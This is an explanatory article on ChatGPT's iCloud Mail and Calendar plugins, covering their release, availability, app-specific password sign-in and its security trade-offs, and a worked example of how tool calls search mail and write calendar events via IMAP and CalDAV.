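# ChatGPT's iCloud Mail and Calendar Plugins

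## What OpenAI released on 27 October 2026

On 27 October 2026, OpenAI released the iCloud Mail and iCloud Calendar plugins, two add-ons that let its AI assistant, ChatGPT, work in a person's mailbox and calendar on iCloud, Apple's online service. Once the user connects an account, ChatGPT can find old emails, summarise the inbox, write and send messages, look up a contact's address, and add or change appointments. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the plugins are available on every ChatGPT plan, on the web, in the desktop app and on iOS, the iPhone's operating system.

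iCloud stores a person's mail, calendars, contacts and other data on Apple's servers and keeps their devices in step, so an appointment that someone enters on an iPhone also turns up on their Mac. It is easy to confuse this service with Apple's apps of similar name. The Mail app on an iPhone is a program for reading mail from almost any provider, and plenty of people use it for Gmail or Outlook. The plugins connect to the service and not to the app. According to PCWPlus' *Már az iCloud-naptáradat és levelezésedet is kezelheti a ChatGPT* (2026), the Mail plugin works only with addresses that end in @icloud.com, @me.com or @mac.com. A Gmail account stays out of its reach even if the owner reads that account in Apple's Mail app every day. This can be an advantage. Someone who uses Gmail for nearly everything and iCloud for odds and ends can, as TecStudio's *ChatGPT invade iCloud Mail e Calendar*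 (2026) suggests, open the smaller mailbox to ChatGPT and keep the main one closed.

OpenAI currently uses "plugin" to mean a package that gives ChatGPT the tools and instructions for some kind of task. Its help page *Plugins in ChatGPT* distinguishes a plugin from an app, which is the connection to an outside service such as Slack. A plugin can combine one or more apps with "skills", which are reusable instructions for a piece of work, and some plugins contain only skills. Users install plugins from a directory inside ChatGPT. Installing a plugin doesn't give ChatGPT access to an outside account, so if the plugin depends on one, the user also has to sign in. For iCloud, this requires an app-specific password, which Apple generates for a single outside program. ChatGPT then uses the plugin automatically when a request is relevant to it, and the user can also select it by typing @ and its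 name.

### From connectors to plugins

OpenAI renamed these links twice within a year, so older articles and help pages use other names for much the same thing.

ChatGPT worked with Google's services before Apple's. On 12 August 2025, OpenAI began connecting it to Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Contacts through what it then called connectors. iThinkDifferent's *ChatGPT now connects to Gmail, Calendar and Contacts* (2025) reported that Pro subscribers got them at once and that Plus, Team, Enterprise and Education accounts would follow within weeks. Users turned them on in the Connectors settings menu. Some people had already been using Gmail and Google Calendar in deep research, ChatGPT's mode for long investigations. Windows Report's *OpenAI Integrates Gmail, Google Calendar & Google Contacts Into ChatGPT* explained that ChatGPT could now bring a relevant email or event into an ordinary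 chat without the user selecting the source manually. BetaNews' *ChatGPT now integrates with Gmail, Google Calendar and Contacts* linked the connectors to the launch of the GPT-5 model and listed other recent additions, which included Dropbox, Notion and Microsoft Teams but no Apple service.

The 2025 reports describe ChatGPT reading from Google accounts, and later coverage describes it sending mail. In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, the reviewer had ChatGPT write a message, checked the details, and clicked Allow. The message was in a work inbox seconds later, though ChatGPT failed to attach a file. The feature worked with Gmail and Outlook accounts. By then the settings menu was called Apps, a term OpenAI had introduced in October 2025.

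The plugin directory followed in July 2026. An earlier version of the help page, OpenAI's *Plugins in Codex*, covers plugins only as packages that help Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with repeatable work. The current version also covers ordinary chats and Work, the part of ChatGPT for longer jobs such as building a spreadsheet or a presentation. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* still uses "app" in a narrower sense, for the link to a service like Google Drive, but users now set one up in the Plugins menu. A 2025 tutorial that begins with Settings and then Connectors therefore has outdated labels, though the basic idea has hardly changed.

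On 20 August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin for Apple Messages. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026) release notes describe it as a feature of the desktop app on Apple silicon Macs. It lets ChatGPT search a person's iMessage, SMS and RCS conversations and prepare or send replies, by default only after the user approves each one. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac* (2026) reports that the plugin needs Full Disk Access, a broad permission to read files on the computer, and controls the Mac through AppleScript and the Accessibility settings. It works in Work and Codex but not in regular chats. According to the technology site tbreak, the plugin runs locally. It therefore requires a suitable Mac, whereas the later iCloud plugins connect to an account on Apple's servers and so can work from a browser or a phone.

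The iCloud plugins arrived more than fourteen months after the Gmail connector, and some Apple customers had found workarounds in the meantime. In *OpenAI Adds iCloud Calendar and Mail Plugins and Dot Texting*, Voorhees (2026) wrote on the site MacStories that he had been using Google Calendar more for several months, although he had never liked it. He did so because it was hard to get Codex or his "dot", one of the always-on agents that OpenAI introduced in September 2026, to use his iCloud calendars. He set up the Calendar plugin immediately and then added the Mail plugin.

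### Who can use the plugins

OpenAI's release notes entry for the plugins is three sentences long, and one of them points to the general help page on connected apps. A post from ChatGPT's X account has the same content in a chattier tone and describes the plugins as "much requested". Hall (2026) reproduced the post that day in *iCloud Mail and Calendar plugins now work with ChatGPT*, on the site 9to5Mac. The release notes entry also appears on OpenAI's main website, where *Versioonimärkmed* (OpenAI, 2026), the Estonian edition of the product release notes, lists it as GA. This stands for general availability, meaning a finished release rather than a trial. OpenAI uses the word "beta" for trials, and applied it the next day to a feature for texting one's dot.

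According to all of these texts, the plugins are available on every ChatGPT plan, including the free one. However, Hesse (2026), in *OpenAI verbindet ChatGPT mit iCloud Mail und Kalender* on the German site mobiFlip, cited OpenAI as saying that they were available at first to all paying plans. That is a mistake, because the OpenAI post embedded earlier in the same article says all plans. Earlier integrations, including the Google connectors, had often started with paying customers, which may explain the error.

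The plugins are available on all plans, but an employee may still be unable to install them, because administrators of workspaces managed by an employer or university can disable individual plugins and the apps inside them. Apps are on by default in Business workspaces. New Enterprise and Edu workspaces start with a selected set of apps, and OpenAI does not state whether iCloud is included.

OpenAI named no countries in the announcement either. Its release notes do list regional limits for other features. The financial-accounts feature is available only in the United States, and Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK could not use dots at launch. The absence of such limits in the 27 October announcement suggests a worldwide release, although OpenAI says generally that a plugin's availability can depend on region.

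Android is missing from the list of platforms, which looks like a real limit rather than loose wording, because OpenAI regularly names Android in the same release notes when a feature reaches it. For example, account switching came to the iOS and Android apps on 30 October, and locked chats, which open only with a PIN or the device's own unlocking method, began to reach both on 20 October. The Android app does have plugins, since OpenAI opened them to voice conversations there on 23 September. The company has given no reason for leaving Android out, and its announcement doesn't specify whether a person who connects iCloud on the web can then ask about their mail from an Android phone. For now, Android users can presumably use ChatGPT's website instead.

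OpenAI makes its current desktop app for both macOS and Windows, and the announcement mentions the desktop app without specifying either system. iCloud users on Windows PCs should therefore be able to use the plugins too, in the app or in a browser.

### What OpenAI lists and what reporters added

The announcement covers four uses: finding emails, catching up on the inbox, checking the schedule and updating calendar events. The first three only read from the account. The announcement doesn't mention that ChatGPT can also send email in the user's name, which is the plugins' most consequential capability.

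MacRumors reported on 27 October that ChatGPT could also manage messages and drafts, send email, look up iCloud contacts, schedule new events and update existing ones. This longer list is OpenAI's own. Voorhees quoted the descriptions that OpenAI displays for the two plugins inside ChatGPT, and they match the MacRumors list almost word for word. The table compares these descriptions with the announcement.

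| Function | Announcement by OpenAI | In-app descriptions, from Voorhees |
|---|---|---|
| Search and read mail | Yes | Yes, Mail plugin |
| Manage messages and drafts | Not mentioned | Yes, Mail plugin |
| Send email | Not mentioned | Yes, Mail plugin |
| Find events | Yes, as checking the schedule | Yes, Calendar plugin |
| Change events | Yes | Yes, Calendar plugin |
| Create events | Not mentioned | Yes, Calendar plugin |
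| Look up contacts | Not mentioned | Yes, both plugins |

OpenAI does not specify whether "manage" means filing messages, marking them as read or deleting them. It lists creating and changing calendar events, but not deleting them. For contacts, it lists only lookup in both plugins, which fits Hesse's statement that ChatGPT can read the address book but not change it.

A dedicated help article would settle such points, and OpenAI has written them for many other services. Its *Connected apps* index lists an article on the Outlook mail and calendar apps, which covers even shared mailboxes and contact management, and others on Slack, Notion, Box and the medical-records system Epic, but none on iCloud. The index is undated, but it must be from 29 September 2026 or later because it includes an article on the Meetings plugin, which OpenAI launched that day. OpenAI may have published an iCloud article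 after that version of the index. Without one, two lines of in-app text are the most detailed official description of what the plugins do.

The number of news reports should not add much confidence on these points. PCWPlus credits MacRumors for its article and TecStudio credits the American site iDrop News, so they repeat the same few facts in Hungarian and Portuguese. The wording also changes between reports. PCWPlus states that the plugins work with dots, while Hall, writing within hours of the launch, only hoped they would and wanted to test it, since ChatGPT's features do not always work together at first. Voorhees is the only one of these reporters who had connected his own account, and he published before he had any results.

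### Apple's part

OpenAI first gained a place in Apple's software through an agreement that the two companies announced on 10 June 2024, at Apple's developer conference. OpenAI (2024) said that Apple would build ChatGPT into the operating systems of the iPhone, iPad and Mac, and that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could pass a question to ChatGPT when that seemed useful. Siri would ask the user before sending the question, or any document or photo with it, and would then present the answer itself. The user therefore reached ChatGPT through Apple's software, which handed over one request at a time. With the iCloud plugins, the user instead starts in ChatGPT, which then connects to the user's account on Apple's servers.

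The partnership seems to have disappointed OpenAI. ChatGPT arrived in iOS 18.2 as an optional extension for general-knowledge questions that Siri could not answer. According to TecStudio, OpenAI had expected more new paying subscribers and deeper integration with Siri and Apple's own apps, but got neither. Apple then chose Google's Gemini as the basis for Siri AI, its rebuilt assistant, which can itself read a person's mail and schedule events. TecStudio presents the plugins as OpenAI's answer to Siri AI, an attempt to get directly from users what Apple had not given it. The order of events fits that reading, but the outlet is inferring OpenAI's motive, and its account of OpenAI's hopes is second-hand. OpenAI has cited only user demand.

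Apple and OpenAI were also opponents in court by the time the plugins came out. Apple had sued OpenAI over the alleged theft of trade secrets, and the case was already under way when MacRumors covered the Messages plugin in August 2026. That same week, The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to* mentioned reports that OpenAI was preparing to sue Apple. In a court filing on 14 October, thirteen days before the iCloud plugins' release, OpenAI alleged that an unnamed employee, who had joined from Apple and returned there after six months, had taken more than a hundred confidential files and given Apple sensitive data about an unreleased OpenAI product. MacRumors' reports do not link the dispute to iCloud or to ChatGPT's access to it.

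There is no public sign that Apple helped build the iCloud plugins, approved them in advance or commented on them afterwards. OpenAI's announcement does not mention Apple as a partner, unlike the companies' joint announcement in 2024. TecStudio's article contains no statement from Apple, although its headline advertises Apple's opinion of the plugins. Apple's role in the Messages plugin was similarly unclear. MacRumors called Apple's involvement unknown, and The Next Web noted that Apple had no part in the announcement.

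OpenAI probably did not need Apple's help to build the plugins. Apple has long let people use their iCloud accounts in other companies' mail and calendar programs. *Access your iCloud Mail, Calendar, and Contacts in third-party apps* gives Apple's general instructions. TecStudio reports that ChatGPT connects the same way. If so, OpenAI could build the plugins without a new agreement, much as the maker of any small email program would.

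## How ChatGPT signs in to an iCloud account

The iCloud plugins sign in with an email address and an app-specific password. The user creates this password on Apple's website and enters it in ChatGPT, so OpenAI never receives the user's main Apple Account password. However, one app-specific password appears to give access to mail, calendars and contacts, and Apple describes no way to limit that access.

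### Setting up each plugin

The fullest description of the ChatGPT side of setup comes from iMagazine's *ChatGPT połączy się z iCloud Mail i Kalendarzem* (2026), a Polish report that draws on MacRumors and the site Cult of Mac. BlueMail's *Email app passwords · iCloud*, a guide from the maker of a mail app, covers the Apple side. Together they give this procedure:

1. In ChatGPT, open Settings, then Plugins, and choose iCloud Mail or iCloud Calendar.
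2. In a browser, sign in to Apple's account website, open Sign-In and Security, and select App-Specific Passwords.
3. Select "Generate an app-specific password", follow the prompts and copy the result.
4. Return to ChatGPT and enter the password with the address that the plugin needs.

A user who wants both plugins has to connect each one separately, as Hesse also reports, so someone who only wants help with appointments can leave the Mail plugin off. There are no separate plugins for Contacts or Reminders. OpenAI's general guide, *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*, doesn't mention iCloud, but it says that some accounts have a menu called Apps instead of Plugins, and that the user may have to select "Install plugin" before "Connect".

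Apple displays an app-specific password only once, when the user creates it, so a user who closes the window before copying the password has to generate another. According to a reply in the Apple user forum thread *why i cannot show my app specific pw*, showing it only once stops anyone who later breaks into the account from reading the existing passwords. It is safer to paste the password into the plugin's setup screen than into a chat, where it would become part of the conversation history.

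### Why mail and calendar may need different addresses

The user enters their iCloud Mail address for the Mail plugin and the primary email address of their Apple Account for the Calendar plugin. The two addresses can differ, according to iMagazine.

The two addresses can differ because an Apple Account is a login for all of Apple's services, and its owner may have opened it with an address from another company. Someone who signs in to their iPhone with a Gmail address and also has an @icloud.com mailbox would enter the @icloud.com address for mail and the Gmail address for the calendar. The Gmail address only identifies the Apple Account, so entering it doesn't let ChatGPT read anything in Gmail. A person with an Apple Account who never created an iCloud mailbox should be able to use the Calendar plugin but would have nothing to connect to the Mail plugin.

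According to Apple's *iCloud Mail server settings for other email client apps*, an ordinary mail program usually signs in to the incoming mail server with only the part of the address before the @ sign, but must use the whole address for the outgoing server. BlueMail calls this difference the most common cause of failed iCloud setups. ChatGPT's plugin presumably handles it automatically, since iMagazine describes the user entering just one address for mail.

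### How app-specific passwords work

With two-factor authentication, a person signs in with a password and then a code that proves they have one of their devices. Many mail and calendar programs have a field for the password but none for the code. Apple therefore lets people generate a separate, app-specific password to enter in the password field, which its servers accept without a code.

Apple introduced app-specific passwords in September 2014 (MacRumors, 2014). They became compulsory for third-party apps that use iCloud data on 15 June 2017, according to MacRumors' *Third-Party Apps Will Need App-Specific Passwords for iCloud Access From June 15* (2017). The change also required users of those apps to turn on two-factor authentication. Without it, BlueMail explains, the App-Specific Passwords section doesn't appear on Apple's account website.

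*How do I remove app specific passwords?*, another thread on Apple's forum, quotes the main rules from Apple's support article. A user can have up to 25 active app-specific passwords and can revoke them individually or all at once. Revoking a password signs out the program that used it until the user generates a new one and signs in again. If the user changes or resets their main password, Apple automatically revokes all of their app-specific passwords. *Using app-specific passwords*, an archived 2018 copy of Apple's article, has the same rules. The limit was already 25 in 2014.

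If ChatGPT users change their main Apple password for an unrelated reason, both plugins will probably stop working, which could surprise them. They will then have to generate a new app-specific password and reconnect.

Apple doesn't seem to tie an app-specific password to one app, despite the name. In the forum thread *App-specific password*, a user asked how a password gets linked to an app, since the setup page asks only for a name. Another user replied that Apple accepts the password from any program until the owner revokes it. The reply isn't a statement by Apple, but it agrees with an older column in Macworld, a magazine about Apple products. According to the column, people can reuse a password, though Apple recommends a separate one for each program or site.

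### Apple's newer "Allow" page

Apple now has another way to connect outside programs. According to Apple, the user of a supported app enters their Apple Account address, then clicks Allow when Apple asks whether the app may access their data. For apps that don't support this method, Apple offers app-specific passwords instead. It advises people to revoke their old app-specific password after switching to the newer method.

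The newer method uses OAuth, a sign-in standard in which the user approves access on the provider's page. The provider then gives the outside program a token, a piece of data that proves the user approved, so the program never handles a password. The provider can limit what each token gives access to, and can cancel one without affecting the others.

Microsoft's Outlook moved to this method in late 2025. In *It's now easier to access iCloud Mail, Calendar, and Contacts in Outlook*, posted on Microsoft's Outlook blog on 30 October, Kalvass (2025) announced that users of the new Outlook for Windows and of Outlook for Mac, iOS and Android no longer had to create app-specific passwords. People who had already connected iCloud would have to sign in again over the following months. In the comments, one person reported having to sign in to Apple every time they opened the app, and another wrote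 that Outlook on the iPhone was stuck on "Updating..." and no longer recognised app-specific passwords, so they couldn't go back to the old method.

Other developers want the same option. In *Apple Account authorization instead of app-specific-password*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, one developer asked Apple to clarify what a paid developer membership guarantees and what needs separate approval. Another is building CERTENTIC Bridge, a read-only connector that gives AI assistants access to iCloud Mail and Calendar, much as OpenAI's plugins do for ChatGPT. This developer submitted an interest form to Apple on 8 October 2026 and had received no response when they posted. CERTENTIC Bridge users have to create app-specific passwords in the meantime. The thread suggests that developers can't switch to the Allow page without Apple's involvement. OpenAI's announcement does not say why its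 plugins use app-specific passwords or whether OpenAI asked Apple for the alternative.

### How ChatGPT's Outlook connection divides access

ChatGPT connects to Microsoft accounts through OAuth, which can divide access into parts. To connect Outlook, a person signs in with Microsoft and approves a set of named permissions. Chico State's guide for students and staff, *Connect Microsoft 365 Apps (Outlook, Teams, SharePoint) to ChatGPT*, calls this step "OAuth consent". OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* lists 14 permissions for the email app and 11 for the calendar app. The table shows those most relevant to the comparison with iCloud.

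| Microsoft permission | What it covers | Outlook Email app | Outlook Calendar app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail.Read | Reading messages | Yes | No |
| Mail.ReadWrite | Reading, creating, changing and deleting messages | Yes | No |
| Mail.Send | Sending messages as the user | Yes | No |
| Calendars.Read | Reading events | No | Yes |
| Calendars.ReadWrite | Reading, creating, changing and deleting events | No | Yes |
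| Contacts.Read | Reading contacts | Yes | Yes |
| Contacts.ReadWrite | Reading and changing contacts | Yes | Yes |

Reading mail and sending it require separate permissions, and the Outlook Calendar app requests neither. If someone connects only that app and ChatGPT tries to read their mail through it, Microsoft's servers should reject the request, regardless of how OpenAI designed the app or how the model behaves.

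OpenAI tells people who see the message "All permissions are required" to reconnect and approve every permission for the apps they selected. Under its similar instructions for Google, a user can connect fewer Google apps but must approve everything each chosen app requests. A user therefore can't normally let the email app read messages without also letting it send them.

Organisations have finer control. According to OpenAI, workspace administrators can turn individual actions on or off, and can remove a permission from the request to Microsoft once they have disabled every action that needs it. An employer could presumably disable sending and remove Mail.Send from the request, so that the Outlook connection can read mail but not send it.

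### What one iCloud password opens

The comparison raises the question of whether an app-specific password created only for the iCloud Mail plugin also gives access to the person's calendars and contacts.

A single app-specific password can very probably open both mail and calendar. According to the Macworld column, Apple lets people use an app-specific password for email, contacts and events, whereas some other companies make them restrict it to one of these or even to a single task such as retrieving email. A 2019 blog post, *Apple ID's two-factor and app-specific passwords leave a lot to be desired*, also complains that Apple has "no scoping of access". Nylas, which sells software for connecting apps to people's mailboxes, documents a single iCloud connector that covers mail, calendars and contacts and signs in with an app-specific password.

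OpenAI says the Mail plugin can look up iCloud contacts, which programs access through a different standard from the one for mail. None of the setup reports mentions a second password for contacts, so the password the user enters for mail seems to give access to the address book as well. By the same reasoning, the password for the Calendar plugin seems to do so too.

Apple gives signing in from an outside "email, address book, or calendar app" as an example of what these passwords are for, but doesn't specify whether one password works for all three. Its mail settings page and instructions for outside apps don't specify this either. The Macworld column and the blog post are several years old, and Apple could have changed its system since. A user can check by entering the Mail plugin's password in an ordinary calendar program. If the calendar loads, the password works for both mail and calendars.

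There is firmer evidence that users cannot limit the password to reading mail. Apple tells them to use the same app-specific password for the incoming and outgoing mail servers, so a program that can read mail with it can also send mail. The published steps for creating a password ask for a name and offer no read-only setting. Any limit on sending must therefore come from ChatGPT's own controls.

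The plugin determines which functions ChatGPT can use, and OpenAI's description of the Mail plugin includes no calendar functions, so ChatGPT should not look at a person's calendar when they have connected only that plugin. The password's wider access would matter mainly if someone stole the password or if OpenAI's software misused it. Using a separate password for each plugin would not reduce that risk, but it would let the user disconnect one plugin and keep the other.

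### Benefits and risks of the method

The main benefit of an app-specific password is that OpenAI doesn't receive the user's main password. MacRumors gave this as a reason for app-specific passwords in 2014, explaining that outside apps can't collect or store a password they never see. The main password, together with a code, opens the whole Apple Account. According to Macworld, an app-specific password gives outside programs access only to email, contacts and events. A user who stops trusting one program can revoke its password without changing the main one.

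However, those three kinds of data are sensitive, especially email. Macworld warns people to guard these passwords as carefully as the main one, because someone who can read a person's email can often get into their other accounts. The intruder can request a password reset from another website and open the emailed link, or read login codes from a bank that sends them by email.

An app-specific password also lasts until someone revokes it, and the rules Apple users quote include no expiry date. OpenAI presumably has to store the password and send it to Apple's servers whenever ChatGPT accesses the account, so that the plugins keep working on the web and on a phone. OpenAI's setup instructions don't describe how it protects these passwords. Anyone who stole one could probably use it in another program and wouldn't need a two-factor code.

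The owner might not notice such a theft. Another Macworld column explains that Apple shows only the date the user created each password, while Google shows when someone last used it. The 2019 blog post makes the same criticism and notes that services such as GitHub and Fastmail also list the internet address and estimated country of each connection. Both texts are old, so Apple's page may show more today.

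OAuth would not remove all of these risks. The permissions for Outlook include offline_access, which lets an app keep its access when the user is away, so OpenAI holds a lasting credential for those accounts too. But a stolen Outlook token is less useful, because Microsoft issues it to a particular app for particular purposes. It's unclear how much Apple's version of OAuth would narrow access. Apple says the user allows an app to access "your data", and does not mention an option to share the calendar but keep mail private.

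The sign-in method is familiar to anyone who already uses an app-specific password in a desktop mail program. A traditional mail program can keep that password on the user's own computer, but the plugins presumably store a copy on the servers of a company that holds such credentials for many people, which makes those servers a more attractive target for attackers.

### How to disconnect completely

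Disconnecting a plugin in ChatGPT and revoking its password at Apple are separate steps, and a user who wants to end the connection permanently should do both.

To disconnect an account in ChatGPT, the user opens Settings and then Plugins, selects the plugin, opens the three-dot menu and chooses Disconnect. OpenAI states that this stops future access through that account. Uninstalling a plugin can also disconnect every account the user connected through it. In its instructions, OpenAI does not specify whether it then deletes a stored app-specific password, but it advises users to review the outside provider's account controls separately.

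The user can also revoke the password they made for ChatGPT on Apple's website, under App-Specific Passwords in Sign-In and Security. Any copy that OpenAI or anyone else still has will then stop working. iMagazine also recommends this step, but says the advice is its own and does not come from OpenAI or Apple. Revoking the password without disconnecting the plugin would also end ChatGPT's access, but would probably leave a broken connection in the settings.

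A clear name, such as "ChatGPT Mail", helps a person with several passwords identify the one to revoke. Someone who created a separate password for each plugin has to revoke both. If another mail program uses the same password as ChatGPT, it will lose access too. Apple's option to revoke all passwords at once is quicker but signs out every program that uses one.

Apple lists apps that the user approved through the Allow page separately, under Account Data Sharing. The iCloud plugins probably won't appear there because they sign in with a password. A user who checks only that list could wrongly conclude that ChatGPT has no access. Neither control deletes emails and appointments that ChatGPT has already brought into saved conversations.

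## How ChatGPT searches mail, sends messages and changes events

Once a user connects an iCloud account, ChatGPT can use it without opening any app on the user's devices. The language model reads the request and writes a structured instruction that other software carries out on Apple's servers. The model then receives the result as text. This process can repeat several times for a single request.

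In this invented example, a user who lives in London but is working in New York for the week types "Find the dentist's email, put the appointment in my calendar and reply to confirm" at 10:00 on Monday 9 November 2026. The steps below illustrate the standards for mail and calendars, not OpenAI's code.

### How a request becomes a tool call

A language model needs other software to open a mailbox. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for software developers, explains how a model can use outside services. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. If the model needs a tool to follow a user's request, it writes a tool call containing the tool's name and inputs, usually in JSON, a text format for labelled values. The developer's software runs the matching code and sends the output back to the model, typically as text. The model then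 answers the user or writes another call.

For the dentist request, the first call might look like this:

```
search_mail {"from": "dentist", "since": "2026-10-01"}
```

After the model writes that line, separate software signs in to Apple's server and runs the search, so the model presumably never receives the app-specific password.

A model can write several calls at once when none depends on another's result. Here it has to read the email first to find out which day to check on the calendar. Because each call depends on the previous result, an early mistake carries through to the end.

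OpenAI recommends a "strict" setting that makes tool calls reliably match the required format. This would stop the model from omitting an appointment's start time, for example, but would not catch a correctly formatted date in the wrong month. OpenAI also advises developers to use ordinary code rather than the model where they can. Time-zone conversion is a good candidate because code can do it exactly.

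The guide covers products that other developers build on OpenAI's models, and ChatGPT's own plugins presumably follow the same principle. According to OpenAI's index of help articles, developers build ChatGPT apps with the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for offering tools to a model. The index doesn't specify whether the iCloud plugins use this protocol.

### Which standards the plugins probably use

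TecStudio, citing iDrop News, reports that ChatGPT connects to iCloud through IMAP and CalDAV, two long-established open standards. OpenAI does not name a protocol for iCloud in its release notes or its general article on connected apps.

The claim is still very plausible. The integration company Nylas documents IMAP for mail, CalDAV for calendars and CardDAV for contacts. *Connect Apple Calendar to ChatGPT*, from Truto, another integration company, explains that developers have to use CalDAV because iCloud's calendar has no modern web interface like those Google and Microsoft offer. An independent plugin called Pear uses the same three standards, plus SMTP, for the 34 iCloud tools listed in Open Skill Index's *Pear*.

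IMAP and CalDAV would not cover everything OpenAI lists. IMAP has no command for sending mail, so the Mail plugin probably uses SMTP for that. Contact lookup probably needs CardDAV.

| Standard | Purpose | Use in the dentist request |
|---|---|---|
| IMAP | Search, read and file messages on a server | Find and read the email |
| SMTP | Send outgoing mail | Send the reply |
| CalDAV | Read and change calendars on a server | Check for clashes and save the appointment |
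| iCalendar | Describe an event as text | Record the appointment's date, time and title |
| CardDAV | Read and change contacts on a server | None, since the email contains the address |

Apple's published settings for mail programs follow this division. They list one server for incoming mail, which uses IMAP on port 993, and another for outgoing mail, which uses SMTP on port 587. A port is a numbered entry point on a server. Both connections are encrypted.

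### Finding the dentist's email

An IMAP search looks for literal text. The dentist's practice is called Harbour Dental, and the word "dentist" appears nowhere in its messages, so the first search finds nothing. A person would see the connection between "dentist" and "dental" at once, but the server only compares letters. The model has to think of another word and try again. The software might then send Apple's server this command:

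```
UID SEARCH SINCE 1-Oct-2026 FROM "dental"
```

The server returns only the ID numbers of matching messages, here 4127 and 4188. The software fetches both messages and passes their text to the model. The first, from 20 October, offers an appointment on Friday 4 December. The second, from 6 November, reads: "We have had to move your visit to Friday 11/12/2026 at 2.30pm. Please allow 45 minutes and reply to confirm."

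If the software fetched only the first matching email, ChatGPT would book and confirm an appointment that no longer exists. The user refers to "the dentist's email" as if there were only one, but there are two, so the model should read both and use the newer one.

The search can also miss the message. A basic IMAP search covers one folder at a time, so if the software searches only the inbox, it won't find an email from the practice that is in Archive or Junk. The date might also appear only in a PDF or a picture, where a text search won't find it.

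OpenAI acknowledges similar problems with its Outlook connection, which uses Microsoft's systems instead of these standards. It warns that a broad search or summary there may return incomplete results or an error. It recommends using a narrower date range and a distinctive sender, subject or keyword, and splitting a large request into shorter periods. The same advice should help with iCloud. For example, "Find the email that Harbour Dental sent last week" gives the model a name and a date range to search with, unlike "the dentist's email".

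IMAP has one command that fetches a message and marks it as read, even if the user has never seen it, and another that leaves it unread. OpenAI's description of the Mail plugin doesn't specify which one the plugin uses.

### Working out the date and time

The date in the newer email, 11/12/2026, means 11 December in Britain but 12 November in the United States. Both dates are still ahead when the user makes the request, so the model can't rule either out as past. The word "Friday" in the email resolves the ambiguity, because 11 December is a Friday and 12 November is a Thursday. Without it, the model would have to rely on weaker clues, such as the practice's address or the earlier offer of 4 December.

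The time is ambiguous too. The email gives no time zone, because a dentist naturally means the time at the practice. The user's laptop, however, is set to New York time. In December, London is on Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the reference for the world's clocks, and New York is five hours behind. The correct conversion is:

- 14:30 in London on 11 December
- 14:30 UTC
- 09:30 in New York

If the software instead treated 2.30pm as New York time, it would save the appointment as 7.30pm in London, hours after the practice has probably closed. The mistake might be hard to spot while the user is still in New York, because the calendar there would show 2.30pm, the same time as in the email.

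An email's technical headers record when the sender's computer sent it and the computer's offset from UTC. That offset is a useful hint, but it is unsafe to copy into a calendar event. The practice sent its first email on 20 October, when Britain was still on summer time, one hour ahead of UTC. If the software applied that offset to a December appointment, it would place the visit at 13:30, an hour early.

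ChatGPT therefore needs to know both the practice's time zone and the user's. OpenAI says its Outlook apps need permission to read the mailbox settings before they can answer in the user's time zone. IMAP has no equivalent setting. The plugin could use the time zones of existing calendar events or information from the user's device. OpenAI says connected apps may also receive an approximate location based on the user's IP address, but this user's location would appear as New York. Adding "London time" to the request avoids the problem.

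Some emails come with an iCalendar file, which contains the date, time and time zone in a format that software can read, so a program that uses the file doesn't have to work them out from the email's text.

### Checking for clashes

The software can now request every event on 11 December from the CalDAV server. Suppose the user has one, a half-hour team call at 15:30 London time. Two events clash if each starts before the other ends. The dentist's appointment runs from 14:30 to 15:15, and the call starts after that, so they don't clash.

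The comparison works only if both times are in the same time zone. A laptop in New York shows the call at 10:30. If the software compared that time with the dentist's 14:30, it would find a gap of hours instead of 15 minutes. The check also ignores travel time. Fifteen minutes may not be enough to get home from the dentist, and a helpful assistant would mention that.

The call is a weekly event that began in 2024. In iCalendar, a repeating event is usually a single entry with a start date and a rule, such as "every Friday". Software that checked only start dates would miss the call on 11 December. CalDAV servers can apply the rule and return each occurrence, but the software has to request this or calculate the occurrences itself.

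### Writing the event

To add the appointment, the software writes it in the iCalendar format and sends it to the server. The central part might look like this:

```
BEGIN:VEVENT
UID:harbour-dental-20261211
DTSTAMP:20261109T150000Z
DTSTART;TZID=Europe/London:20261211T143000
DTEND;TZID=Europe/London:20261211T151500
SUMMARY:Dentist (Harbour Dental)
END:VEVENT
```

UID is the event's unique identifier, and DTSTAMP records when the software wrote this version. The Z at the end of that line stands for UTC. DTSTART and DTEND give the start and end, and SUMMARY is the title the user sees. The label "Europe/London" names a time zone with all its clock changes, which makes it safer than a fixed difference from UTC, particularly for events that repeat through spring and autumn.

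The software also has to choose a calendar. Many people have separate ones for home, work and family, and some share theirs with relatives, so an appointment in the wrong calendar could be visible to the whole family. OpenAI tells Outlook users to specify the target calendar when they work with shared ones, and this also makes sense for iCloud users.

Connections sometimes fail after the server has saved an event but before it has reported success. If the software then tries again with a new identifier, it creates a duplicate event. CalDAV lets the software prevent this by reusing the same identifier and file name and telling the server to save the file only if none with that name exists. OpenAI lists no function for deleting events, so a user with a duplicate may have to remove it in a calendar app.

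### Changing an event that already exists

Changing an event is riskier than adding one, because a mistake can damage an existing event. Suppose the user sees the 15-minute gap and adds, "Move Friday's team call to 4pm so I have time to get home."

The call is one entry with a weekly rule, so changing the entry's start time to 16:00 moves every call in the series. To move only the call on 11 December, the software has to add an exception that identifies the original occurrence and gives its new time. Calendar apps usually ask whether to change one event or the whole series. ChatGPT has to infer this from the user's words, and "Friday's team call" could mean either. "Friday" is also unclear, because on 9 November it would normally mean 13 November, not the day of the dentist's appointment.

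Another risk is that someone else edits the event at the same time. A CalDAV update replaces the whole file, including the parts the software didn't mean to change. Suppose ChatGPT reads the team call at 10:05 and the user's assistant adds a new video link from another computer at 10:06. If ChatGPT saves its older copy at 10:07 with the new call time, the link disappears.

CalDAV servers give each version of an event a tag to prevent this. The software can send the tag of the version it read and ask the server to save the change only if the tag still matches. In the example it no longer matches, so the server rejects the update. The software then has to fetch the newer version, change the time there and save again. The check is optional, and OpenAI's published descriptions don't mention it.

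An edit can also send messages to other people. Under an extension to CalDAV, the server sends invitations and updates when the organiser saves an event that has guests. If the user organised the team call and invited six colleagues, moving it could notify all six without ChatGPT using its tool for sending email. If the software listed Harbour Dental as a guest on the new appointment because its address was in the email, the practice could receive a calendar invitation as well as the reply.

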